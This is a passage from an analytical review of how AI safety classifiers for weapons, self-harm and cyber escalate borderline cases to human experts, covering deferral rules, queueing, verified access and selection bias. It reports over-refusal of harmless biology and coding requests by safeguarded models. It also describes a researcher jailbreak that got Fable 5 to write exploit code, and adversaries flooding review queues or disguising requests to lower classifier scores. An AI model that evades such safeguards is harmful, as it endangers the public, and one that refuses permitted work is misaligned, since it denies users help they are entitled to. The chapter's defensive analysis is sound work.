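Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) at Zefr, a company that classifies online content, tried a simpler method than training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, they left the moderation model unchanged and trained a small second model to predict whether the moderation model's verdict was right. The second model used the probabilities behind the verdict, the moderation model's stated confidence, and whether its answer was that the evidence or the policy was inconclusive.

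They compared this with standard uncertainty rules, including the margin between the two most likely answers. The test sets contained about 900 judgments of English texts and about 300 judgments of short videos in 12 languages. In the table, "ranking accuracy" is the chance that a rule gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct verdict than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Moderation model and data | Escalated by margin | Escalated by second model | Ranking accuracy, margin | Ranking accuracy, second model |
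|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, text | 331 | 148 | 83.6% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | 315 | 227 | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, video | 107 | 80 | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 90 | 20 | 75.2% | 68.3% |

The second model was better at finding mistakes on text for all seven moderation models tested, but the results on video were mixed. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

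For GPT-4o mini on text, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $38 with the second model, $132 with the margin rule and $127 with no escalation. Their formula counts the saving twice when a reviewer catches a mistake, because it leaves out the cost of the mistake and then also subtracts that cost from the total. They also set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a mistake. If each cost were counted only once and both kinds of mistake cost the same, no review would be worth that price, because deciding by coin toss would cost only 50% of the cost of a mistake on average. The study is good evidence that a second model can find errors in text moderation, but weak evidence about how much money escalation saves.

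Their two "inconclusive" answers could be useful even without the rest of the method. They distinguish missing facts from unclear rules, so the system can send cases with missing facts to an experienced reviewer and cases with unclear rules to whoever writes the rule. Experts' "cannot tell" verdicts should make the same distinction.

### Are the riskiest cases the ones to review?

The review band already suggests that they aren't, since a company can simply block a request that is almost certainly harmful. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a different reason, which is that a reviewer can't correct every mistake they see. They ranked answers by

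risk × ease of correction × severity / cost of review

and compared this with ranking by risk alone. Their benchmark had 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and reviewers could check 144.

| Measure (lower is better) | Ranked by risk | Ranked by review value |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers nobody reviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers still uncorrected after review | 88.1% | 71.6% |

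Ranking by risk and ranking by review value sent almost the same number of wrong answers to reviewers. Both had to leave at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed, because there were only 144 reviews. But ranking by review value selected about 102 wrong answers that a reviewer could correct from the available evidence, compared with about 43 for ranking by risk.

However, the severity of the wrong answers left unreviewed rose by 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new ranking favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct but count as minor in the benchmark, and in one breakdown it left every exaggerated claim unreviewed. The benchmark's scores for ease of correction and severity were set by type of error, and no people took part, so the experiment shows what the formula does rather than how real reviewers perform.

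For safety classifiers, a request that an expert can't judge from the text is the equivalent of an uncorrectable answer. An expert's time is better spent on a jargon-filled question they can settle. But a company that ranked cases only by how easily experts could settle them would neglect the hardest weapons requests. To avoid this, it could reserve some review time for severe topics, or obtain missing information, such as proof of authorisation, before sending the case to an expert.

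### Queues and delay

Reviewing one case delays every case behind it in the queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a system that accounts for this delay. The system makes a provisional choice to keep or remove each social media post, then sends the post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from relying on that choice exceeds the loss from the extra delay. It estimates the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the expected loss needed to send a post to review rises as the queue grows.

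In a simulation of 500,000 time steps, posts arrived faster than reviewers could handle them, and the number of reviewers repeatedly dropped from nine to two. The queue-aware rule stayed close to an ideal benchmark throughout. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the number of reviewers but not to the backlog.

Lykouris and Weng also point out that a topic can be borderline on average without needing much review. If every post on a topic is very slightly harmful, the company can remove them all. A topic that looks safe on average may need more review if a few of its posts are extremely harmful and the classifier can't tell which.

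*To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. A language model answered each question 20 times, and the system used the agreement among the answers to decide whether to accept the most common one or send the question to an expert. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. With no queue, the system should send a question to an expert when the model has less than a 75% chance of being right. That threshold falls as the backlog grows.

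The table gives results for 100,000 medical exam questions and one small model, Qwen3-4B. The extra cost is the cost above that of an ideal rule that is given the model's accuracy at each level of agreement in advance.

| Rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Considers the queue and makes a cautious estimate of accuracy | 40 |
| Makes a cautious estimate but ignores the queue | 5,248 |
| Considers the queue but treats the level of agreement as the accuracy | 2,579 |
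| Considers the queue but trusts the average accuracy seen so far | 2,237 |

In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, ignoring the queue led to 24 to 450 times the loss of the best rule. In the ninth, the model was right about 95% of the time, so few questions went to the expert and the queue was almost always empty. When the expert was fast enough to answer every question immediately, considering the queue made no difference.

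Treating the level of agreement as a probability failed because agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy on these questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the model was right only 79% of the time. A company that applies the review band to raw classifier scores could make the same mistake.

Both studies assume experts are never wrong, and the second uses questions with known answers. The exact ratios won't carry over to weapons requests, but the effect of a backlog should, because it depends on the experts' capacity, not the subject.

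### What a flood of borderline cases does

Waiting times rise very quickly when reviewers are almost fully occupied. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) simulated a change at Facebook that raised the share of time reviewers spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%. The work grew by only 3%, but the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 seconds.

A standard queueing formula shows why. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, a single reviewer's average time to a decision is

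review time / (1 − share of time occupied)

Suppose one specialist is always on duty and averages ten minutes per case, or six decisions an hour. Real borderline cases arrive at 4.8 an hour.

| Planted cases per day | Share of time occupied | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50 minutes |
| 12 | 88% | 86 minutes |
| 22 | 95% | About 3 hours 30 minutes |
| 29 or more | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

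An adversary could more than quadruple the wait by planting only 22 cases a day. In the earlier biology classifier example, an adversary needed 40,000 messages a day to outnumber the real borderline cases in the training pool. A live queue is much easier to disrupt than a training set because experts have to deal with every case that arrives, while a company can draw a small sample from the training pool and ignore the rest.

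A queue-aware rule keeps the backlog under control, but an adversary can still benefit from it in another way. When the penalty for each review rises from 2 to 6, the system stops reviewing requests with a probability of harm between 0.2% and 0.6% and allows them, so a harmful request rated at 0.5% gets through. It also starts blocking requests between 40% and 80%, including some from honest researchers that an expert might have cleared.

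The per-account and per-cluster limits described earlier also help here, if the system applies them before a case joins the queue. A separate queue for severe topics would stop a large number of ordinary cyber questions from delaying a decision about a pathogen. Experts can also make one decision for a group of near-identical requests, as long as the surrounding conversations don't differ in a way that would change it.

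### Block, allow or give a limited answer

A system needs a fallback decision for cases that are waiting for an expert and for those no expert will see. Lykouris and Weng's provisional decision works well for social media, where a post does more harm the longer it stays up but a reviewer can still remove it later. A chatbot can't take back an answer, so a provisional block is usually easier to correct than a provisional answer. The chatbot can still answer a blocked request later, though the user may no longer need the answer by then.

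A limited answer is often a better compromise. The system might explain general principles without giving a procedure, or pass the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with biology requests to Fable 5. Suppose, using invented figures, that a limited answer carries a loss of 3 if the request is harmless, because the user gets less help, and 50 if it is harmful, because the user still gets a little help.

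| Probability of harm | Allow | Limited answer | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 10.0 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| 30% | 300.0 | 17.1 | 7.0 |

At these costs, a limited answer is the best automatic action when the risk is between about 0.3% and 12%. Allowing limited answers also reduces the need for experts. When a review costs 6, the review band shrinks from 0.6%–40% to 6.4%–40%, because below 6.4% a limited answer costs less than a review. Flooding the system with planted cases also no longer gets a full answer to a request with a 0.5% risk.

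The result depends on how much a limited answer would help an attacker. If a limited answer to a harmful request had a loss of 500 instead of 50, it would be the best choice only when the probability that the request is harmful is between about 0.6% and 1.4%. A company should therefore have experts test limited answers on each topic before relying on them. The losses also differ for self-harm, because a refusal can itself hurt someone in distress.

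### Labels that arrive only for escalated cases

The company gets a label from live review only when it escalates a case. This is called selective feedback. If the classifier gives a topic a 0.05% probability of harm, the system allows every request on that topic and experts never see one. The real share of harmful requests could then rise to 2% without changing the review data. Likewise, the system could keep blocking a topic that the classifier gives an 85% probability of harm long after most people asking about it had good reasons.

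The last row of the medical exam table shows how this can start by chance. That rule relied on the average accuracy observed so far. If the model happened to get the first few questions right at some level of agreement, the rule stopped escalating questions at that level, so it received no more labels that could correct its overestimate of the model's accuracy. Saketos and colleagues found that the runs with the fewest escalations had the highest extra costs. On one set of mathematics questions, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs of the same rule.

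Their remedy resembles the one Ye and colleagues used for dividing a budget. It assumes the model's accuracy is near the bottom of the plausible range, so the system keeps escalating cases to experts until it has enough labels to stop. This cautious rule avoided both the failures and the wide spread of results.

Caution about the current case isn't always enough, however. In another simulation by Lykouris and Weng, one type of post was harmful half the time and the other 95% of the time. One rule also allowed for uncertainty, but chose posts only by how much a review would help with that post. The queue of the first type was always longer and more valuable by this measure, so the rule never sent a post of the second type for review, and no labels were collected to show that nearly all of them were harmful. Reserving one place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions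 solved the problem.

Another approach is to send experts any unfamiliar case. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues propose a classifier that guesses only when a new query falls inside a region that experts have already labelled, and asks an expert about the rest. This could catch a new kind of request that the safety classifier wrongly scores as harmless. But the number of queries it needs to learn the regions reliably grows exponentially with the number of features used to represent the text, so Réveillard and colleagues also offer a version that guesses more readily. A company with modern text representations would probably need that version. Unfamiliar messages also include a lot of junk, as in active learning.

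Experts also need occasional checks. Mou and colleagues note that a system that has stopped deferring to a tired expert gets no new evidence of whether the expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring a case now and then to check.

The simplest protection is a small random audit of the cases the system decided automatically. If experts reviewed 30 random requests a week from the topic whose harmful share had risen to 2%, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request within five weeks. A company can't do this for every topic, but it could rotate through them and return more often to those where a miss would be most serious. These audits should have reserved time, because they rarely overturn a decision and a busy team would otherwise drop them first.

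## How expert review differs for weapons, self-harm and cyber classifiers

In every field, the methods for choosing and escalating cases need a score, a weight for how serious each kind of mistake is, and an estimate of how often the expert is right. These inputs differ so much between weapons, self-harm and cyber that one review process won't suit all three. A nuclear physicist may know why a question is alarming but be forbidden to explain it, while a clinician may have less than an hour to decide. A penetration tester may understand a request but not know whether the sender has permission to do the work.

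| | Weapons | Self-harm | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can judge | A small number of scientists, some with security clearance | Clinicians and specially trained reviewers | Security professionals |
| What limits the material they see | Secrecy about weapons, user privacy | The privacy of people in distress | Customers' private code |
| What usually decides a case | Purpose, which may show only across many requests | The person's state, which may show only across a conversation | Authorisation, which the text often doesn't mention |
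| Time available for a verdict | Often days | About an hour | Seconds, if a developer is waiting |
| Cost of a miss | Possibly mass casualties | Death or serious injury | A successful attack |
| Cost of a false alarm | Slower research and medicine | Less help for the user, or a frightened relative | A security flaw that stays unfixed |
| Who has reason to deceive | State programmes and other determined attackers | Few people, though some hide their distress | Attackers who pose as defenders |

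The time limits work only if the system can do something safe while it waits for expert review. That is easier for weapons, where it can block the request, than for self-harm, where a refusal may hurt the user.

### A nuclear classifier tested without shared secrets

Of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that safety classifiers cover, nuclear weapons show the problem of secrecy most clearly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, employs people who can recognise a dangerous question but can't tell a private company everything they know. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so it couldn't simply send them to the agency. The two organisations built a classifier together as follows:

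1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models for dangerous answers in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test cases, some concerning and some benign, and ran the classifier on them.
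5. The NNSA checked the classifier's verdicts, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Anthropic concluded that the system probably wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

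The test was too small to support that conclusion. Since every error was a miss, a miss rate of 5.2% and an overall error rate of 3.8% imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning and only about 81 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of benign prompts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81. That classifier would flag 360 of every 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

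Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported in August that Anthropic had started running the classifier on a limited share of Claude conversations. It raised false alarms on some conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by news from the Middle East. Software that summarises several flagged conversations together later identified these correctly as discussions of current events. Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught its own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is a useful blind check, but the testers used deliberately concerning prompts, which are easier to catch than disguised ones.

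The agency's experts worked on a list of indicators and on invented cases, not on conversations picked by a selection rule. Outsiders can't plant cases in a test set that the company writes itself. But the set covers only what the company thought of, and Anthropic says that its synthetic examples were clear while real conversations were often ambiguous. The company could write new synthetic cases that imitate its real false alarms and near misses, and ask the agency to judge them. The experts would then judge cases closer to the policy boundary without reading anyone's conversations.

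### Why weapons reviewers need an account's history

Biology is difficult to review because a harmful project can consist entirely of requests that look useful. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse contains five case studies on biological weapons, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Common Dreams quotes Anthropic as saying that requests which look beneficial individually can show clear warning signs when an analyst puts them together.

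Suppose one account in 100,000 is working on a weapon, and a certain kind of request is three times as common from such an account as from an honest one. A single request raises the probability that the account is working on a weapon to only 0.003%, far below a 1% threshold. Eight such requests, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, and raise the probability to about 6%. A classifier that scores messages separately would pass all eight, and uncertainty sampling would never select any of them for expert review.

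However, the eight requests are rarely independent. A doctoral student with an unusual thesis topic might send all eight in an afternoon, and after the first, the other seven would reveal little more about the student's purpose. A specialist can tell whether the requests form a normal research project or whether some make no sense for the stated aim. A user's history can also clear them of suspicion, as it did with the conversations about the Middle East.

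To save experts' time and better protect users' privacy, a company should use software to combine the evidence from each account's messages and send experts only the few accounts that stand out. It should also record the experts' verdict on the account rather than copy it onto every message. If experts decide that an account was working towards a weapon, and the company then labels all 50 of its messages "harmful", the classifier will learn to block ordinary questions about growing cells.

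### Verified access

Verified access replaces some judgments about messages with one judgment about a person or an institution. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals a version of its models with looser biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September 2026, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable sends life sciences research and development questions to a less capable model, while Mythos answers them for people in the program, with the other safeguards still in place. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. A separate Cyber Verification Program does the same for defensive security work. By November the newest model in the series was available only through these programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

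OpenAI runs similar schemes. Applicants to its trusted access program for life sciences must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and OpenAI checks that their research purpose fits their institution's mission. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for select institutions, also considers biosafety and security controls. In describing that program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

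Verifying senders helps because it lowers the starting odds that a request is harmful. Suppose a toxicology request from an unknown sender has a 5% chance of being harmful, and the system blocks anything above 1%. If verification divides the odds by 20, the chance falls to about 0.26%, and the system can allow the request without an expert having to guess the sender's purpose from the wording.

Vetting a laboratory instead of reviewing each of its requests can also save expert time. If a laboratory sends 2,000 borderline requests a year, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, while vetting the laboratory might take 20. But one wrong decision about the laboratory would let through all 2,000 requests. Engadget describes the people in Anthropic's biological cases as scientists, so a scientific career is weak evidence of good intentions. A stolen account or a dishonest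 employee can also get past a check on the institution.

For these reasons, a company still needs to monitor verified users. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will instead store the data on the customer's systems, and the customer will do any human review by default. A hospital or security firm can find out what an employee was authorised to do, which Anthropic's reviewers usually can't, but it may be reluctant to report its own staff. Anthropic will also presumably get fewer expert labels from the customers whose work is most likely to be ambiguous.

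Verification also makes highly technical requests on the ordinary version more suspicious, because honest professionals move to the verified one, so the company needs to recalibrate its classifier. Recalibration would be hard on honest researchers who can't join the verified version. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working to expand access abroad.

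### Self-harm: distress, indirect speech and a one-hour target

Messages about suicide are ambiguous because people in distress hint, joke, change the subject or say less than they mean. They usually aren't trying to deceive a classifier. Experts can misread them too, as the low risk ratings in Bentley and colleagues' study suggest.

The most detailed public description of live review in this field is OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend, relative or carer whom OpenAI may alert if they seem to be in serious danger. The contact has to accept the role first. After that:

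1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.
4. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short notification by email, text message or in the app.

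People review every notification before it goes out, and OpenAI aims to do so in under an hour. The notification includes only the general reason, not the conversation. OpenAI consulted clinicians on the design but doesn't say whether the reviewers are clinicians.

A team this small couldn't review everything an ordinary self-harm classifier flags. In the earlier example, a million messages produced 10,470 flags. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 1,745 hours, so if they all arrived in one day, about 73 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. Trusted Contact avoids this because users must opt in and the monitoring is limited to serious concerns. But a narrower automated step misses more cases, and reviewers never see the ones it misses.

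False alarms can do harm even when reviewers catch them. ChatGPT tells users that their contact may be notified before anyone has reviewed the case, so a user who was quoting a song may feel uncomfortable, and a user in real distress may stop writing. The first step therefore needs a higher threshold than a screening model that works silently. People who don't want their contact to know may also start to understate how they feel.

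A one-hour target makes the order of review important. The classifier's score is a poor guide, because the likeliest case isn't always the most urgent. A better measure would be

priority = chance the reviewer will act × harm from another hour's wait / review time

Suppose one user has a 90% chance of needing a notification but is with family and has an appointment tomorrow. Another has a 30% chance but seems to be in danger tonight. If a notification is needed, an hour's wait does 1 unit of harm in the first case and 20 in the second. Both cases take ten minutes to review, so multiplying the chance by the harm gives the second more than six times the priority. These figures are invented, and clinicians would have to estimate the real harm, probably as a few broad levels of urgency. The company would also need to set a maximum wait, or a steady run of urgent cases could leave the first user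 waiting all night.

### Risk that shows only across conversations

Some signs of danger become clear only in light of something the user said earlier, perhaps in a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the company may later explore similar methods for biology or cyber.

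Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write a summary, how much earlier context it should consider and for how long. This uses scarce experts efficiently, because one decision about how far back to look affects every later conversation.

OpenAI reports large gains on tests built from difficult cases:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
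| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The figures describe how often the model gave the intended safe response. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In the first case, four in ten responses would still be unsafe. The tests also measure ChatGPT's replies, not whether a classifier or reviewer detected the danger.

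In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a company gives such summaries to human reviewers, a reviewer with an hour to decide would save time but might accept factual mistakes, so the original messages should be one click away. Training labels are not urgent, so the expert should probably read the original messages first.

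### Cyber: shared tasks and a moving rule

Because attackers and defenders share so many tasks, Anthropic decides some cases in advance. Its prohibited category includes a few tasks that defenders do regularly but that help attackers far more. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block these regardless of who asks. They also block high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to users it knows are legitimate.

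These defaults make the expert's job much easier. A penetration tester only has to decide which category a task belongs to, without guessing whether the sender has authorisation, and two testers are more likely to agree on the category. However, honest professionals must apply for verified access or use a weaker model.

Part of the cyber rule also depends on what other AI models can do. In July 2026 Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to refuse to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, but saw little danger in it finding the ones they could. As competing models improve, a request that should have been refused can become acceptable. Cyber labels therefore go out of date faster than self-harm labels, so a company should date them and ask experts to recheck those that depended on what other models could do.

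False blocks in cyber also reduce safety directly. If a false block does 10 units of harm and a miss does 100, the system should block when the chance of harm exceeds 9%. If the false block also leaves a flaw unfixed in widely used software, it might do 40 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 29%. *Made with Fable 5.1* provides the best available evidence of how much the safeguards interfere with ordinary work. On one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its ordinary safeguards, while the same model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1. Some of the gap may be chance, but Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable's results.

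### What a safety margin does to expert labels

Anthropic says the safety margin is meant to protect against both ordinary classifier errors and attempts to evade the classifier. Suppose a harmful request would normally score 4%, but its sender disguises it well enough to divide the odds by five, which lowers the score to about 0.8%. A system that blocks at 0.5% would still stop the request, while one that blocks at 1% would let it through. However, the lower threshold also blocks every request that scores between 0.5% and 1%, and if the scores are accurate, at least 99 in 100 of those are harmless.

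A wide margin also limits what someone gains by getting slightly past the threshold. They can get answers to requests that the company blocked only as a precaution, but clearly harmful requests remain blocked. Anthropic thought that all the successful attempts against Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

When a classifier blocks many harmless cases to leave a wide safety margin, expert labels for cases near its blocking threshold usually add little. Experts will call nearly all of these cases harmless, which the company already knew when it chose to block them. The labels become valuable when the company wants to narrow the margin, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. At other times, experts would do better to label cases deeper inside the blocked region, where the line between high-risk and low-risk dual use falls.

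### A classifier retrained after an outside report

In June 2026 an outside report determined what Anthropic's cyber team worked on. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of the report, the US government applied export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Access returned on July 1.

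Anthropic concluded that the report had exposed a borderline behaviour in the safety margin. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Even so, Anthropic trained the stricter classifier mentioned earlier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms.

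A scoring rule that measured only the harm a label could prevent would not have put this behaviour first. Anthropic worked on it because a credible outsider had found it and the government had acted. That was reasonable, since the suspension might otherwise have lasted longer, but the decision had little to do with how much attackers stood to gain. Anthropic doesn't say how many more false alarms the change caused, so outsiders can't judge whether it was worth making on safety grounds alone.

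In September Anthropic began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits, so some of what the classifier had learned to block in June was probably acceptable three months later. Anthropic says Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. It attributes part of the drop to the new permission, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at applying the same rule.

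Outside reports will probably continue to direct expert time. Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways around its cyber safeguards. But reports reflect what researchers choose to look for, and a team that retrains after every report may keep blocking more requests similar to behaviours that are freely available from many other models. Before the team retrains, an expert should judge how much the reported behaviour would add to an attacker's abilities. The company should also measure the extra false alarms before it releases the fix.

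Blocking a request on the strongest model doesn't end the need for expert review either, because requests that Fable's classifiers block go to Opus models. In a threat report covering misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people had used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in the cyber cases, but found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That may mean the stricter safeguards worked, although Fable had been available for only part of the period and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

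### Stricter limits for some users of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, says Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

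Flagging an account is the reverse of verified access. If a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 20, the toxicology request that had a 5% chance of harm from an unknown sender has a 51% chance from a flagged one. Flags can be wrong, though, and security professionals are the most likely to be flagged by mistake because their daily work looks like an attack. If refusals count towards the flag, one false alarm could lead to stricter limits, more refusals and a stronger flag. A penetration tester's time might be better spent reviewing flagged accounts than single requests, because clearing one account prevents many later mistakes.

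OpenAI also says that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, but the overview gives no false positive rate. SecureBio's biology test, described earlier, found that Astra refused more harmless requests. Both results can be true because OpenAI used challenging requests from real traffic and from its testers, while SecureBio wrote its own biology questions. A gain averaged over many subjects can hide a loss in one, which is a good reason to report false alarms separately for each field.

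OpenAI repeatedly tests Astra against weaknesses found in earlier rounds. An expert's verdict on a reported failure can therefore remain useful for years as a test case, even if it adds little to the training data.

### What companies disclose about review

Companies now publish a fair amount about who reviews cases and what happens afterwards, but much less about how cases reach a reviewer.

| System | What the company discloses | What the same announcement leaves open |
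|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Who wrote the indicators, how the test worked, one kind of false alarm | Which flagged conversations people read, and how often they overturn the classifier |
| OpenAI's Trusted Contact | Human review of every notification, a target of under one hour | How reviewers order cases, how many alerts they reject, how often they meet the target |
| Anthropic's cyber classifier | The safety margin, the retraining after a report | How it chose training cases, how far false alarms rose |
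| OpenAI's limits for GPT-6 Astra | Stricter refusals for users flagged as high risk | What causes a flag, and whether a person confirms it |

These gaps don't mean the companies choose cases badly or don't use active learning. They have a good reason to keep the details private, because an adversary who knew the selection rule could plant cases to match it. A company could instead publish a few totals, such as the share of reviewed cases that it drew at random, the share that came from reports and the share in which the expert overturned the system's decision. Outsiders would learn a lot from these totals, and an adversary would learn much less than from the selection rule.

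### Which methods suit which field

The choice of review method depends mainly on whether an expert can decide a case from the material available. Uncertainty sampling suits self-harm better than weapons, because a clinician who sees the whole conversation can often decide an unclear case, and few people write self-harm messages to waste a reviewer's time. Live review suits self-harm for the same reason. For weapons and cyber, the company can usually block the request or use a weaker model while it finds out who is asking.

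| Method | Weapons | Self-harm | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Weak alone, because disguised requests can score as safe | Good, if experts see the whole conversation | Good for sorting tasks into categories, poor for judging authorisation |
| Cases written by experts | Very useful, because real examples are rare and secret | Useful for indirect speech, but real messages are better | Useful for new kinds of task |
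| Review of past activity | Essential for hidden projects | Essential, within strict privacy limits | Useful for checking flagged accounts |
| Verified access | Strong fit for professional research | Little use, because identity doesn't show distress | Strong fit for defensive work |
| Live expert review | For a few severe cases | Strong fit, ordered by urgency | For a few cases where a block would be costly |
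| Following up outside reports | Useful but rare | Useful, often too late for the person concerned | Strong fit, after a check on severity |
| Random audit of flagged cases | Finds research blocked by mistake | Finds needless alarms | Finds blocked coding and defensive work |
| Random audit of unflagged cases | Very unlikely to find a miss | Can find common kinds of missed distress | Can find common errors, but rarely a serious attack |

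## Checking what the expert labels bought

After a month of expert labelling, a company will want to know how much harm its classifier still misses and whether the labels improved it. It can't learn either by averaging the labels it bought for training, because a selection rule chose those cases for their difficulty. As Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Active Testing*, the cases a model is least certain about tend to be harder than average, so testing on them will probably overstate its error. Google's evaluation on selected ads had a similar weakness.

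*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that training with the same bias can hurt simple models such as linear regression but help neural networks. A company may therefore need to correct for selection only when it evaluates a classifier.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

Suppose a classifier has allowed 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 lie near the threshold. Experts label a random 150 of those 1,000 and a random 50 of the other 99,000.

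| Group | Cases | Labelled | Found harmful | Cases each label stands for | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 1,000 | 150 | 30 | 6.7 | 200 |
| All others | 99,000 | 50 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 |

The raw rate is 30 in 200, or 15%, which describes neither group. The correction is to weight each label by one over its chance of selection:

estimated harmful cases = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the cases found harmful

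A case near the threshold had a 15% chance of selection, so each of the 30 harmful ones represents about 6.7 harmful cases. This gives an estimate of 200 harmful cases, or 0.2% of the 100,000.

That figure rests on finding no harmful cases in only 50 labels. If 5.8% of the other 99,000 cases were harmful, a random sample of 50 would still have a 5% chance of containing none. The result is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%, or nearly 6,000 unseen harmful cases, and the limit is higher if experts miss some of the harm they read. The borderline group's total is less uncertain, at roughly 140 to 260 after allowing for sampling error. Labelling the remaining 850 borderline cases would remove that sampling error but would not narrow the estimate for the other 99,000.

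The effective sample size, a standard measure of how much precision is lost to unequal weights, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 200 labels it is 51, so they estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 51 randomly chosen labels would.

Large weights also magnify mistakes. One harmful verdict among the 50 would raise the estimate from 200 cases to 2,180, so a second expert should check any such verdict. If experts wrongly called 1% of harmless cases harmful, the larger group would add about 990 false cases to the estimate on average. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false.

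A small number of misses can still mean poor recall. If the classifier also blocked 800 harmful cases, 200 misses would give it a recall of 80%, but another 5,760 unseen misses would lower that to about 12%.

### Cases with no chance of selection

Weighting works only if every case could have been chosen. If the company had labelled the 150 cases closest to the threshold, the other 850 would have had no chance of selection, and no weighting could make up for their absence. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of 164 studies in a field that also depends on scarce experts, notes that many selection rules similarly take the top-ranked cases without defined selection probabilities.

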